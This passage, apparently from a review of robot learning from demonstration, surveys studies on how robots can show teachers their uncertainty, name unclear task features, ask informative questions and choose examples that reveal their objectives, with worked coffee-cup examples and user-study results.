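A robot can also show what it would do in situations the teacher has not demonstrated, instead of showing its uncertainty. Sena and Howard (2019), in *Quantifying Teaching Behaviour in Robot Learning from Demonstration*, first tried this with 30 novices who guided a small robot arm through a maze. After each demonstration, a screen displayed the robot's predicted paths from 140 starting points, green if they reached the goal and red if they failed. The teacher could quickly see which area still needed a demonstration.

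Teaching efficiency was measured as the share of starting points the robot had mastered, divided by the number of demonstrations. Its median rose from 7.6% without feedback to 13.4% with the coloured paths. This is an increase of 76%, although the paper describes it as an improvement of about 180%, which is roughly the new median as a percentage of the old one. Adding rules about where to demonstrate next brought no significant further gain. Everyone taught under all three conditions, apparently in the same order, so practice may explain part of the increase.

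In the second experiment, 36 people at a plant nursery taught a larger arm to pick plants from a tray of 100 and drop them in a bin. Drawing all the paths was no longer practical, so the robot performed test runs instead. Each person taught three sessions of up to 15 minutes with one kind of feedback.

| Feedback during the lesson | Mean efficiency | Demonstrations that taught the robot little | Plants left unlearned |
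|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12.8% | 54 | 499 |
| Repeats the plant just shown | 13.9% | 51 | 619 |
| Tries plants the teacher chooses | 15.3% | 39 | 485 |
| Tries the four corners and the centre | 23.5% | 6 | 827 |

Repeating the last plant helped people catch mistakes such as demonstrating the wrong plant, but it did not show them how the robot would handle the others. Letting people choose the tests did not help much either, apparently because novices do not know which tests would reveal a gap in what the robot has learned. Similarly, the teacher in the coffee-cup example would not think of moving the laptop.

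The last column shows a drawback of the fixed tests. With nine people, three sessions and 100 plants, each group had 2,700 chances to leave a plant unlearned. The fixed-test group had the highest efficiency but left about 31% unlearned, compared with 18% in the group without feedback. Its teachers' demonstrations were more useful, but they gave too few. Sena and Howard suggest that the teachers either stopped too early or ran out of time, since the five test runs after every demonstration lasted about 25 seconds each, or two minutes in total.

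Unlike a measure of uncertainty, test runs can reveal a mistake the robot makes with high confidence. But the software needs a criterion for success to colour a path green or red. In the maze, it could check for collisions. If the criterion doesn't include the laptop, a path straight past the laptop will be green.

Howard's group later tried to make people better teachers. In *Training People to Reward Robots*, Sun, Zhu and Howard (2025) gave novices guidance based on machine teaching, the study of which examples a learner needs most. They report that robot learning improved by 89% on the skill the novices practised teaching and by 70% on skills the novices had not seen in training.

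### Newer displays

Several recent systems give feedback during data collection, but few display learned uncertainty. *RoboPocket* (2026) uses a phone to overlay the movement that the current policy predicts, and users must spot the weak points themselves and record corrections there. VR-DAgger, a May 2026 system cited in *Correct Robots Before They Make Mistakes* (2026), is closer to the inflatable bags, judging by its title, which describes "uncertainty-guided on-policy correction" in virtual reality.

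Other systems signal to people during a demonstration whether the robot could physically perform the motion. In *Feasibility-aware Imitation Learning from Observations through a Hand-mounted Demonstration Interface* (2025), a visual signal of this kind significantly improved the learned policy but slightly increased mental demand and effort. *Feasibility-aware Imitation Learning from Observation with Multimodal Feedback* (2026) then compared vision, touch and both together on inserting a peg and tracing a circle. The robot succeeded most often after demonstrations with both signals. Vision alone worked better than touch alone in one task and worse in the other, but people tended to prefer touch to vision in both.

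## Telling the teacher which part of the task is unclear

A teacher who feels an air bag inflate beside the laptop knows that the robot is unsure there, but not whether it is unsure about the laptop, the tilt of the cup or the height above the table. In the mock welding study, each feature had its own bag, but the researchers chose at random which feature to signal. A robot that could work out for itself which feature is unclear could simply name it in a sentence.

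In May 2026, Merker and colleagues compared such a sentence with two simpler ways of requesting more demonstrations. In one, the robot just asks for them. In the other, it first performs a rollout, a run of its current policy, so that the teacher can see and correct what it would do.

### Finding the unclear feature

The Ambiguity-Sensitive Querying method looks for underspecified features, whose importance the demonstrations leave unclear. It starts by measuring how much each feature varies between demonstrations. If a teacher cares about the cup's distance from the laptop, she will keep that distance similar each time. Otherwise, the distance will vary with whatever else she is doing.

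The following data are invented. They describe five demonstrations of carrying the coffee cup.

| Feature | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clearance from the laptop (m) | 0.10 | 0.45 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.35 | 0.039 |
| Uprightness (1 = vertical) | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.00005 |

The average clearance is 0.34 m. The squared differences from it add up to 0.157, and dividing by 4 (one less than the number of demonstrations) gives a variance of 0.039.

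The features have different scales, so the robot cannot compare the two variances directly. It needs to know what variance to expect for each feature when a teacher attends to it and when she does not. Merker and colleagues get these reference distributions by simulating demonstrators for every combination of attended and ignored features. They repeatedly draw ten demonstrations from each and record the variances, which approximately follow a chi-squared distribution, the standard shape for the variance of a small sample.

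For the invented data, suppose the simulations give an average clearance variance of 0.01 when the teacher attends to clearance and 0.04 when she ignores it. For uprightness, suppose the averages are 0.0001 when she attends to it and 0.01 when she ignores it. Under chi-squared distributions with four degrees of freedom, the observed clearance variance is about 23 times as likely if she ignored clearance as if she attended to it. The observed uprightness variance is about 3,700 times as likely if she attended to uprightness as if she ignored it.

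The robot then scores every possible set of underspecified features:

P(set | variances) ∝ P(set) × product of P(variance | attended or ignored) over all features

Two features give four possible sets. If all four are equally likely beforehand, "only clearance" gets a probability of 96%, "neither" gets 4%, and the other two together get less than 0.1%. The robot picks the most probable set and puts it into a fixed template: "I am uncertain about how to handle distance to the laptop."

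Multiplying the probabilities assumes that the features vary independently, which is often untrue of real movements. The number of sets also doubles with every added feature, so a language model (GPT-5.2) first removes features that a typical person would not consider necessary for the task. In the simulated kitchen-table scene, the model removed the distances to an apple, a bowl, a fork and a marker.

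In simulation, the robot recovered the reward faster when it requested demonstrations of the features it had detected than of random ones. There was less to gain when the neglected feature was the cup's height above the table, because simulated teachers who attended to the other three features tended to keep the cup low anyway, so the learned behaviour was good from the start. A robot using this method may therefore request demonstrations that barely change its behaviour.

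### Indifference and inattention

The variance of 0.039 shows that the teacher did not control clearance consistently, but not why. The model multiplies each feature's β by its weight, so the product is zero both for a teacher who cares about clearance but is not paying attention to it (weight 2, β = 0) and for one who pays attention but does not care (weight 0, β = 5). The model therefore gives any particular demonstration the same probability for both teachers.

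The language model's filter helps somewhat, because most people want coffee kept away from laptops. But it has no information about this teacher. Merker and colleagues resolve the ambiguity by directing her attention to the laptop and asking for more demonstrations. If she now keeps the coffee well away from it, the earlier variation was an oversight. If she still passes it at all distances, the robot has better reason to conclude that she does not mind. They also suggest that a robot could first ask whether the feature matters, which would spare an indifferent teacher the extra demonstrations, but they have not tested this.

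Low variance can also mislead. At the original desk in the laptop example, the variance of clearance is zero, so this detector would class the feature as well taught, even though the robot's belief about the feature's weight is still 50/50. The detector is useful when the teacher is inattentive, but when the scene is uninformative, the robot has to check its belief instead.

### Weighting old and new demonstrations

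Once the robot has named a feature, it has reason to interpret the new demonstrations differently from the old ones. Merker and colleagues set a low β on the named feature and a high β on the rest for the old demonstrations. They reverse this for the new ones, since the teacher is now presumably concentrating on the named feature.

Suppose a teacher makes two careless straight runs past the nearby laptop. The robot then says it is uncertain about the distance, and she takes the detour once. The table shows the robot's belief that w = 2, which starts at 0.50, with β = 5 for high and β = 0 for low.

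| Robot's assumption | After two straight runs | After the detour |
|---|---|---|
| She always attends to everything | 0.05 | 0.18 |
| She attends to length first, then to clearance | 0.50 | 0.66 |

In the first row, the careless runs outweigh the correction. In the second, those runs don't change the robot's belief about the laptop, so one detour is enough to make the robot favor the correct answer. The belief reaches only 0.66, compared with 0.82 after a detour by a fully attentive teacher, because the robot assumes this teacher is no longer thinking about length. If so, length gives her no reason to avoid the longer route, and choosing it is weaker evidence that she cares about the laptop.

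Merker and colleagues tune both values on simulated teachers rather than setting the low one to zero. The scheme still relies on the robot making a correct diagnosis and the teacher following its request. If the robot names a feature that the teacher had demonstrated carefully, it will discount good evidence.

### What twelve people did with the three requests

The user study tested the requests with a real robot arm carrying a mug. The researchers told all 12 participants that the mug should stay upright, close to the table, away from the laptop and away from people. Each participant received all three kinds of request in a balanced order. For each kind, they gave three demonstrations with the distance to a person as the underspecified feature and three with the distance to the laptop.

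The researchers combined these with a fixed set of earlier demonstrations and learned a reward function. They then took the 20 test paths that this function scored highest and evaluated them under the true reward. They report the results as fractions of the range between the best and worst test paths.

| Request | Change in reward | Workload score | Participants who liked it best |
|---|---|---|---|
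| No guidance | −0.018 | 28.1 | 2 |
| Rollout | −0.016 | 28.3 | 5 |
| Sentence naming the feature | +0.021 | 25.6 | 5 |

The sentence improved the learned reward slightly, by about 2% of the range, while the other two requests made it slightly worse. The sentence's advantage over each of them was significant (p < .001).

However, this comparison combines the effect of the sentence with the effect of the weighting. Only the demonstrations that followed the sentence received the special weighting, because the robot could presume only then that the person was attending to the right feature. Without that weighting, the same demonstrations changed the reward by −0.017, about the same as in the other two conditions. When the researchers applied the weighting to all three conditions, the condition with the sentence still had the best result, but none of the differences was significant (all p ≥ .183).

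The study therefore supports the method as a whole, but it does not show that people demonstrate the task better after hearing the sentence. Much of the benefit may come from how the robot interprets the demonstrations. A deployed robot could still use that benefit, because telling people what to focus on justifies the weighting. With only 12 participants, the study could also have missed a moderate improvement in the demonstrations.

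The sentence led people to control the other features less closely, as one would expect if they were concentrating on one feature. For example, when the sentence was about the distance to the person, the distance to the laptop varied 3.4 times as much between participants as it did without guidance.

People also differed more on the named feature, distance to the laptop. The standard deviation of their average distances rose from 0.062 without guidance to 0.137 after the sentence, while the overall average barely changed (0.378 and 0.380, in the study's units). Merker and colleagues suggest that people understood "uncertain about distance to the laptop" in two ways. Some demonstrated a safe working distance, which brought the mug closer than before, and others kept as far away as they could. The sentence named the right feature but didn't make clear what the robot needed to know about it.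 The researchers suggest adding a picture of the intended behaviour.

They also made sure the sentence always named the correct feature. This was a sensible way to isolate the effect of the wording, but it meant no participant had to deal with a wrong diagnosis. Because participants knew all four goals and had reason to follow them, the study also did not test whether the method can recognise a teacher who truly does not care.

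The rollout had the opposite problem. Participants often misidentified the underspecified feature after watching it, even though they had only four goals to choose from. Five of the 12 still liked it best, some because they found it easier to repair a path than to demonstrate one from scratch. Those who preferred the sentence liked having one thing to focus on. Workload did not differ significantly (p = .48), probably because people guided the same arm through much the same movement each time.

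### Using the diagnosis to ask better questions

A robot can do more of the work by showing two paths and asking which the teacher prefers. In their October 2026 follow-up, Merker and colleagues use the same diagnosis to choose these questions. The robot keeps its belief about well-taught features, discards what it had inferred about underspecified ones, and assumes that irrelevant features have weights near zero. Most of its remaining uncertainty is then about the underspecified features, so the questions it expects to be most informative are about them.

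Another 12 people answered questions with and without this corrected belief, and with and without a sentence naming the unclear feature. After ten questions, each change had significantly improved the learned reward, and each made the other more beneficial. With the sentence, people also found the questions easier and reported less workload, but their rankings of the conditions did not differ significantly (p = .231). As in May, the researchers supplied the correct diagnosis.

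Participants rated the physical demand at 3.8, compared with 31.7 for the people who had guided the arm in the May study. This is unsurprising, since the participants were comparing simulated paths. Overall workload did not differ significantly between the two groups.

In the follow-up's simulations with only one underspecified feature, the learned reward improved over the first few questions, then declined if the simulated person kept judging by that feature alone. Someone who compares two routes only by clearance will always choose the one with more clearance. Her answers show that she wants clearance, but not how much extra distance it is worth. One participant was similarly unsure how much priority to give the named feature over the others. Merker and colleagues propose widening the person's attention beyond that feature as the robot learns, but they leave open when to do so.

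The simulations also show that if the robot mistakenly flags a feature it had already learned correctly, it discards that knowledge and performs worse until it relearns the feature from the answers to new questions.

### Questions that reveal what the robot knows

A robot's questions also incidentally give the teacher an impression of what it has learned. If the robot offers a choice between a path with the cup upright and one with it tilted, the teacher will probably assume that the robot has not learned to keep the cup upright. Habibian and colleagues note in their review that some earlier systems made the options easy to tell apart. This makes a question easier to answer, but it may not give the teacher an accurate picture of what the robot knows.

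Habibian, Jonnavittula and Losey (2021), in *Here's What I've Learned*, published in a journal in 2022, have the robot choose the question with the highest value of

information gained about θ + λ × teacher's belief in z

Here z summarizes what the robot has learned. It contains the average and standard deviation of each feature across the behaviours that the robot currently considers right. The second term is the probability that the teacher, after seeing the last few questions, would assign to the correct summary, and λ sets the weight of this term. At λ = 0, the robot considers only its own learning.

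To estimate the teacher's belief, the robot assumes that she expects its questions to resemble what it has learned:

P(question | z) ∝ exp(−squared distance between z and the question's own averages and standard deviations)

In the scene with the laptop near the path, suppose a robot always keeps the cup upright but is undecided between the two routes. The routes have clearances of 0.1 m and 0.4 m, so the robot's summary has an average clearance of 0.25 m with a standard deviation of 0.15 m, and an uprightness of 1 with no variation. A question that offers both routes with the cup upright matches this summary exactly. If the robot instead tilts the cup to an uprightness of 0.5 on the detour, the question fits a robot that is also unsure about tilt.

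Suppose the teacher initially considers both kinds of robot equally likely. The model predicts that she will be 53% sure of the correct summary if the robot asks the first question, but only 47% sure if it asks the second instead. Three questions like the first would make her 59% sure, and three like the second 41%. A single question changes her belief only slightly, which agrees with the paper's simulations, where simulated people who remembered only the latest question did not improve their understanding but those who remembered three did.

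These simulated people interpreted questions exactly as the robot assumed they would, so the simulations cannot show that the assumption is right. Better evidence comes from an online survey in which 50 people watched questions chosen only to reveal what the robot had learned, and correctly judged which of three preferences the robot was sure about.

Habibian and colleagues then ran two studies, each with a real robot arm and ten people, to compare questions chosen using their combined objective with questions chosen only for information. In the first study, people found the combined questions easier to answer and more revealing. Their ratings of the robot's final learned behaviour did not differ significantly.

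The second study tested whether people could tell what the robot had learned. In a sorting task, the researchers prevented the robot from ever learning which cup to pick up. After 12 combined questions, participants recognised that the robot had not learned this preference but had learned the other two. After purely informative questions, they were undecided about all three.

In a stacking task, participants decided when the robot was ready to work alone. The robot usually needed two to four questions to learn the task. Participants typically stopped after about six of the combined questions, but with purely informative questions they answered all 12 and still did not choose to deploy the robot. Ten people is a small sample, but these tasks had right answers, so the results do not depend on whether participants felt well informed.

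Some participants did not know how to answer when each option was right in one way and wrong in another. A sentence telling them which feature to judge would probably help, but it would again hide how they weigh one feature against the other.

### Showing what would have to change

Sometimes the robot has only a policy that turns camera images into actions, with no weights to explain. *Diagnosis, Feedback, Adaptation* (Peng, Netanyahu and colleagues, 2023) describes a household robot that has handled ceramic and metal mugs but crashes when its owner asks for a glass one. The owner sees the crash but may blame the coffee table the robot hit.

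In their method, she first demonstrates what the robot should have done. The software then edits the image of the scene, changing concepts such as an object's material, colour or shape. It looks for the smallest number of changes that would make the existing policy act as she did:

minimise the number of changed concepts, subject to |policy's action − her action| < ε at every step

Here ε is the largest difference the designer will accept. If changing the mug from glass to ceramic is enough for the robot to succeed, the robot shows the teacher the successful run alongside the failed one. The successful run is a counterfactual demonstration, which shows how the robot would have behaved in a slightly different scene. The robot then asks whether the material should matter. If she says no, the software makes copies of her demonstration with the mug in other materials and retrains the policy on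 them. But if she regards the glass object as a cup and wanted a mug, those copies would wrongly train the policy to treat it as a mug.

This question addresses the same ambiguity as high variance does in the coffee example, since the software can find what affects the robot's behaviour but only the user can decide whether it should. People need help identifying what affects the behaviour. In a pilot, Peng and colleagues asked five people to pick out the relevant concepts without counterfactuals, and none did better than chance. Two included too many concepts because they were unsure what would affect the robot, and three left some out because they did not imagine how else the scene might look.

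In the main study, 20 people gave 240 responses about simulated failures. They identified the cause significantly more accurately with counterfactuals than from the failed behaviour alone (p < .001). The benefit was largest for a robot arm task with objects in 29 shapes and 81 colours. People apparently saw each failure alone first, so seeing it a second time may have improved their accuracy. The comparison also nearly revealed the cause, because the successful scene differed from the failed one only in the relevant concept.

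In a separate test, people decided whether the concept should matter. When the instructions made it relevant, for example by asking for the blue object, people correctly rejected the proposed change 79% of the time. In the other 21% of cases, the software would have taught the robot to ignore something the user had asked for. The method also needs a list that includes the concept at fault and an editor that can change it. Software provided the corrective demonstrations, so the study did not measure how much effort it takes a person to give one.

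### Choosing between a name and a demonstration

Naming a feature works well when the robot has reliably identified what it is unsure about and the teacher can tell what kind of answer to give. "How close may the cup pass to the laptop?" is probably better than "I am uncertain about distance to the laptop", because it makes clear that the robot needs a minimum distance, not the greatest possible one. If the robot does not know whether the teacher cares about this distance at all, it should ask that first.

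Showing the teacher a run is more useful than describing the problem in words when the robot's features leave out what she has in mind, because the robot then cannot name what is unclear. If it cannot tell open cups from closed ones, a sentence about distance would mislead her, while a run with an open cup might let her notice the real problem. A run is also safer when the diagnosis is doubtful, provided that the scene makes the fault visible.

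If the robot can vary one feature at a time, it can both name the laptop and show a near and a far route, with the cup upright in each. Once it knows that she prefers the far route, it should stop drawing her attention to the distance from the laptop and offer detours of different lengths, so that she can show how long a detour she would accept to avoid the laptop.

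## Choosing examples of behaviour that show the robot's objective

The teacher cannot easily pick a scene that reveals a robot's fault, but the robot can use its estimate of the objective to search for scenes where that estimate visibly affects its behaviour.

### Why most scenes reveal little

Suppose the robot has learned w = 0 from careless teaching, and the teacher now watches it carry the cup. She considers w = 0 and w = 2 equally likely at first, and she interprets the robot's motion with the noisily rational model at β = 5, just as the robot interpreted hers.

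In the original teaching scene, the robot goes straight, which is equally likely under either weight, so she stays at 50/50 however often she watches. With the laptop near the path, the robot goes straight again, and her belief in w = 0 rises to 0.82, just as the robot's own belief did after a careless straight run there. An exact reasoner, who assumes the robot always takes the best route, would be certain after one run, because a robot with w = 2 would have taken the detour. Even an exact reasoner would learn nothing from the original scene, since the straight route is best there under both weights.

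Most everyday situations reveal little about a robot's objective. In *Enabling Robots to Communicate their Objectives*, Huang, Held and colleagues (2017) describe a self-driving car that stays in its lane at the speed limit on an empty highway, whether it is aggressive or cautious. For their experiments, they generated 21,216 highway scenes, each with three lanes and one other car. By their definitions, the self-driving car has to react to the other car in only a third of the scenes.

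### Letting the robot pick the scene

Huang and colleagues reverse the roles in inverse reinforcement learning, so that the person infers the weights in the robot's objective. Their robot predicts what a person would infer from each run it could show her, and picks the runs that lead her to the correct weights. It assumes that she updates her belief by Bayes' rule after each run.

The robot plans its best path in each available scene and calculates how strongly she would believe in its actual weights after seeing it. It shows her the scene with the highest result, then repeats the search for the next one. It stops after ten scenes, or sooner if no further scene would strengthen that belief. In the laptop example, it would choose the scene with the laptop near the path.

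Cakmak and Lopes (2012), in *Algorithmic and Human Teaching of Sequential Decision Tasks*, had used a similar search to teach software that reasons exactly. The search picks one scene at a time, so it can miss a better combination, but they show that the set it finds narrows down the weights at least 63% as well as the best possible set.

Their examples also show what makes a scene informative. In one task, an agent crosses a map with two kinds of ground, one of which carries a higher penalty. The search picks a starting point from which a long route over the low-penalty ground is only just better than a short route over the high-penalty ground. One demonstration from there was enough, whereas the learner needed about 8 to 16 times as many from random starting points to do similarly well.

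The same principle applies to detours around the laptop. If a detour adds 0.3 m to the path and 0.3 m to the clearance, a robot should take it whenever w is above 1. If it adds 0.55 m to the path for the same clearance, the robot should take it only if w is above 1.83. So an exact reasoner learns much more about the weight of a robot with w = 2 from seeing it take the longer detour than from seeing it take the shorter one.

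### What an observer can tell apart

For the driving scenes, the exact model needed only one example. Every other set of weights the researchers considered would have produced a slightly different path in that scene, so an exact reasoner could rule them all out. But people do not notice when a path is a few centimetres off, and they cannot work out whether it was the best one possible.

Huang and colleagues therefore tried several approximate models of the observer. Each compares the path she saw with the path that a given θ would have produced. The difference can be measured by the reward lost under θ, the physical distance between the paths, or whether the paths involve different types of manoeuvre, such as merging in front of another car or behind it. An all-or-nothing observer rules out θ if the difference exceeds a tolerance τ. A gradual observer multiplies her belief in θ by exp(−λ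 × difference).

The table applies these models to the straight run past the nearby laptop, using an assumed average distance of 20 cm between the two routes and made-up values of τ and λ.

| Observer | What she does with w = 2 | Belief in w = 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Exact | Drops it | 1.00 |
| Reward, gradual (λ = 5) | Multiplies it by exp(−5 × 0.3) = 0.22 | 0.82 |
| Reward, all-or-nothing (τ = 0.5) | Keeps it, as the run loses only 0.3 | 0.50 |
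| Distance, gradual (λ = 5 per metre) | Multiplies it by exp(−5 × 0.2) = 0.37 | 0.73 |
| Distance, all-or-nothing (τ = 0.1 m) | Drops it | 1.00 |
| Type of route | Drops it | 1.00 |

The second row is the same noisily rational model as before. For the type of route, the gradual and all-or-nothing versions give the same result, so five approximate models remain.

A robot with the wrong model of its teacher may stop showing examples too early. If it assumes the last kind of observer but the teacher is the third kind, it will show her one run and stop while she still finds both possibilities equally likely.

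### The driving study

To test which model suits real people, Huang and colleagues recruited 191 participants online, of whom 161 passed an attention check. Each participant watched a simulated car drive in scenes chosen with one of the models. The car's reward function had five features, including its distance from another car, its acceleration and its turning, weighted so that the car was not overly cautious about keeping its distance.

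Participants then looked at six new scenes, picked which of four possible paths in each best matched the car's driving style, and rated their confidence from 1 to 7. A correct answer scored the confidence rating, and a wrong answer scored minus that rating.

People saw more examples with the approximate models than with the exact model, but the number of examples had almost no correlation with their scores (r = 0.03). People scored best when the examples were chosen for the all-or-nothing observer who compares physical distance. They did significantly better than people who saw the exact model's single example (p = .025). However, the researchers picked this observer as the best of five and tested it on the same scores, which makes a low p-value easier to get. Most of the other approximate models led to scores little better than the exact model's.

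The more practical comparison is with a robot that shows random scenes. Another 28 people who passed the attention check watched eight of these. People who saw the best model's examples scored higher than this group, but the difference was not significant (p = .23). People who saw the exact model's example seemed to score lower than those who saw random scenes.

### Showing both sides of a choice

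Huang and colleagues looked for the reason and found that people did well on manoeuvres they had already seen. People who had seen the car merge in front of another car but never behind one tended to assume it would always merge in front. They then did worse on scenes where it merged behind than people who had seen no merging at all.

Examples therefore need to cover the different things a robot might do. A robot with w = 2 that shows only detours could make the teacher think it goes round every laptop. It should also show her a scene where it goes straight past a laptop because the detour is too long to be worth it.

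The researchers changed the search so that it added examples of any manoeuvre the observer had not yet seen, once further examples would barely raise her belief in the robot's true objective. They tested this with 53 more people. The added examples improved scores overall, though only marginally. The paper gives p = .07, but its F value of 1.82 corresponds to about .18, so one of these numbers is probably a misprint.

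Coverage combined with the best observer model did significantly better than random scenes (p = .049), but random scenes with coverage added did not (p = .159). This is weak evidence that the observer model contributes anything beyond coverage, because two p-values can fall on either side of .05 by chance. The researchers also note that they did not correct for multiple comparisons.

### Doubts about the model of the observer

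If people only inferred the car's weights, they would not need to see every manoeuvre. Huang and colleagues concluded that inference about rewards could not be the whole explanation. The chapter on this work in Huang's doctoral thesis, *Optimizing for Robot Transparency* (2019), draws on the 2017 paper and a 2019 journal article.

Huang also considered whether people expect the car to do what they remember it doing in similar situations. She compared several models with the participants' confidence ratings. The five inference models had correlations with the ratings of between 0.34 and 0.40, and a model based only on remembered examples had a correlation of 0.40. A hybrid, in which a person expects a path only if both inference and memory make it likely, had correlations of between 0.40 and 0.61. This suggests that people use both. But Huang tested the hybrid on ratings she already had, and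 did not use it to choose new examples.

Huang also simulated observers who overlook one of the car's features, such as its acceleration. Teaching them was much less effective. If an observer reasons exactly but ignores acceleration, the car's path may make no sense under the correct values of the other weights, leading the observer to rule out the right answer. Observers who considered an extra feature learned about as well as before. A robot choosing examples should therefore check that the teacher has noticed the features that matter, such as the tilt of the cup.

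The method also assumes that the robot does whatever is best under its reward function. A policy learned by imitation or by trial and error may not be optimal for any reward function. For such policies, Huang instead shows people critical states, where the choice of action matters most.

The search also needs one set of weights to communicate, and a robot that is still learning and has a 50/50 belief does not have one. If it picks w = 0 as its best guess and shows that convincingly, the teacher will think it has made up its mind. It would do better to ask her about the two routes than to show her one of them.

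### Ordering examples for a human learner

Lee, Admoni and Simmons, at Carnegie Mellon University, extended this idea in *Machine Teaching for Human Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2021) with three techniques borrowed from how people teach one another. The robot chooses scenes with little visual clutter, and it keeps consecutive scenes similar so that the learner can see what changed. Choosing examples in these two ways helped people on difficult tests. The third technique, scaffolding, starts with easier examples and works up to harder ones, but it had no strong effect.

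One possible reason is that the robot misjudged which examples would be informative. Whether the learner gains anything from a run depends on what she expected to see instead. *Reasoning about Counterfactuals to Improve Human Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Admoni and Simmons, 2022) illustrates this with a delivery robot for which crossing a patch of mud is as bad as taking three steps. The robot first takes two extra steps to go around the mud. The learner can infer that crossing mud is at least as bad as two steps, but it could be far worse. In the next scene, the detour would take four extra steps. She may expect the robot to go around again, but it goes straight through. She now knows that crossing mud is between two and four steps' worth of bad.

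The standard method would rate this example lower, because it compares the robot's path with paths that differ by a single action. One of these paths detours to avoid the mud and then goes through it later. The learner is unlikely to have had that path in mind, because no sensible robot would take it. Lee and colleagues instead sample weights that the learner might currently believe the robot uses, and calculate the path she would expect under each. The robot then shows her the run that would rule out the largest share of the weights she still considers possible.

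They tested this online with 216 people and kept the data from 212. Participants learned three tasks with abstract shapes in place of mud and other objects, so that they couldn't guess the penalties. They then predicted the robot's path in new scenes. Half saw examples chosen by the standard method, and half saw examples chosen to differ from what they would expect. Within each half, one group learned the features a few at a time, for example mud first and battery charging later, and the other learned them all at once.

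| Examples | Features | Easy tests correct | Hard tests correct | All tests correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard method | Together | 91% | 39% | 67% |
| Standard method | A few at a time | 88% | 35% | 66% |
| Based on expectations | Together | 75% | 42% | 63% |
| Based on expectations | A few at a time | 91% | 45% | 68% |

Lee and colleagues report that when the robot's examples were chosen with people's expectations in mind, people did worse on easy tests (83% against 90%, p = .002) and better on hard ones (44% against 37%, p = .048), with no significant difference overall. The table shows that the loss on easy tests came entirely from the group that learned about all the features together. In two of the three tasks, this group also saw examples that were less informative than the best available, because the researchers wanted every group to see the same number of examples. The group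 in the last row did as well on easy tests as any other group, though its lead on all tests was not significant.

People also found the expectation-based examples harder work (p = .03) and watched them more often. Lee and colleagues suspect that the first few were too surprising. Someone can learn a lot from a run that contradicts what she believes, but only if she can work out why the robot behaved that way.

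The researchers were more successful at predicting which tests people would find hard. They estimated that a test would be harder if fewer of the weights a learner might believe in would lead her to the right path. People answered 86% of the easy tests correctly, 71% of the medium ones and 40% of the hard ones. A robot could use these estimates to pick questions at the right level.

### Testing the learner during the lesson

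In both studies, the robot chose its examples in advance and assumed that everyone would learn from them as the model predicted. In *Closed-loop Teaching via Demonstrations to Improve Policy Transparency* (Lee, Simmons and Admoni, 2024), the robot checks this assumption as it teaches.

Suppose a robot with w = 2 has shown the teacher two runs. In the first, it took a detour that added 0.3 m to its path. In the second, it went straight because a detour would have added 0.9 m. In both scenes, the detour offered 0.3 m of extra clearance. If she understood both runs, she should infer that w is between 1 and 3. The robot now asks her to predict its route in a scene where a detour adds 0.5 m to the path and 0.2 m to the clearance. That detour is worthwhile only if w is above 2.5, so the robot would go straight. If she predicts the detour, she probably overestimates the weight the robot gives to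 staying clear of laptops.

In Lee and colleagues' method, the robot would then show her the correct route beside her own and give her a remedial example for this misunderstanding. It would keep testing her and giving feedback until she answered correctly. The tests look different from the examples and contain more clutter, so that she cannot pass by remembering a picture.

To decide what to show next, the robot uses a particle filter, which keeps many guesses, called particles, at the weights she has in mind, each with its own probability. Every example or wrong answer divides the possible weights into those that fit it and those that don't. The guesses that fit count equally, and the others lose probability exponentially the further they are from fitting. In the laptop example, her wrong answer would shift probability towards guesses above 2.5. The group's earlier model ruled out weights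 completely, so it could not adjust when someone failed a test on a point it had treated as learned. The new model can replace improbable guesses and start again if her answers contradict it too strongly.

In a user study, this method reduced the regret of people's test answers by 43% compared with a baseline. Regret is the reward the robot would lose by taking the path a person predicted. For example, predicting the detour in the test above has a regret of 0.1, and predicting a straight run in the scene with the 0.3 m detour has a regret of 0.3. Regret falls when people make fewer or less serious mistakes, so it can fall even if they don't get many more answers exactly right.

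### Letting people ask for examples

A robot can let the user ask about what confuses her instead of testing her to find out. *Evaluating the Role of Interactivity on Improving Transparency in Autonomous Agents* (Qian and Unhelkar, 2022) distinguishes direct instruction, in which software chooses the examples, from indirect instruction, in which the user sets up a situation on the screen and sees what the robot would do in it. The paper's system, AI Teacher, offers both. It also asks occasional quiz questions, but doesn't tell users whether they were right.

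Twenty-four people each learned the behaviour of three simulated robots: one rescued patients, one navigated a room and one sorted rubbish. They used a different kind of instruction for each robot and could see 25 actions. With the combined system, they could divide these actions between the other two kinds of instruction as they liked. Afterwards they predicted the robot's action in 20 situations and ranked its objectives.

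People predicted actions better with the combined system than with direct instruction alone for all three robots. The gap was clearest for the sorting robot, at 90% against 68%. But only eight people learned about that robot with each method, and across the whole study the kind of instruction had no significant effect on predictions (p = .17) or rankings (p = .22). The two methods also chose their examples differently. Qian and Unhelkar used the selection method of Huang and colleagues for direct instruction alone, but used one that plans several steps ahead for the combined system. Any advantage could therefore come from the better planning as well as from the freedom to ask.

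People who could only ask did about as well as those with the combined system. This is surprising because the people teaching a robot to pick plants gained little from choosing its test runs themselves. Asking probably helped more here because the simulated robots followed simple rules, such as putting out the fire before picking up the patient, which a user could test by adding or removing an object. It is harder to think of a test that would show which of 100 plants a robot cannot reach.

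In the questionnaire, 92% of participants rated the examples they had set up themselves as important. One said that someone could run through the software's examples without paying attention if there was nothing to try out. Three quarters wanted both kinds of instruction and to choose the balance themselves.

Many people found the navigation robot the hardest to understand, although it had the fewest possible situations, only 400. It sometimes drove backwards, which people did not expect. The sorting robot had about 80,000 possible situations, yet many found it intuitive. A designer will therefore probably need more examples when a robot behaves unusually, even if its task has few possible situations.

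### Learning from the robot's possible mistakes

Teachers sometimes show pupils a wrong solution and ask them to explain and correct it. Narayan (2025) tried this with two tasks from the studies by Lee and colleagues in *Teaching Robot Policies to Humans Using Erroneous Examples*, a thesis that appeared online in August 2026. All participants saw the same examples of the robot's correct behaviour, then took tests with feedback. In each test, one group only predicted the robot's path, and a second group also explained its predictions in writing. A third group first saw a wrong path, explained what was wrong with it, and then gave and explained the right one. The wrong paths came from the most common mistakes people had made in the earlier research.

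Of the 39 participants, 30 came back a day or so later for a second test. The groups did not differ significantly on either test, in correct answers or regret. Between the two tests, the people who had only made predictions got slightly worse while the other two groups improved, and Narayan takes this as a sign that explaining helps people remember. But these differences were not significant either (p = .59 for correct answers and p = .23 for regret). With only 8 to 12 people in each group, a few individuals could have produced them. Narayan estimates that a proper study would need at least 20 people per group, and possibly 40.

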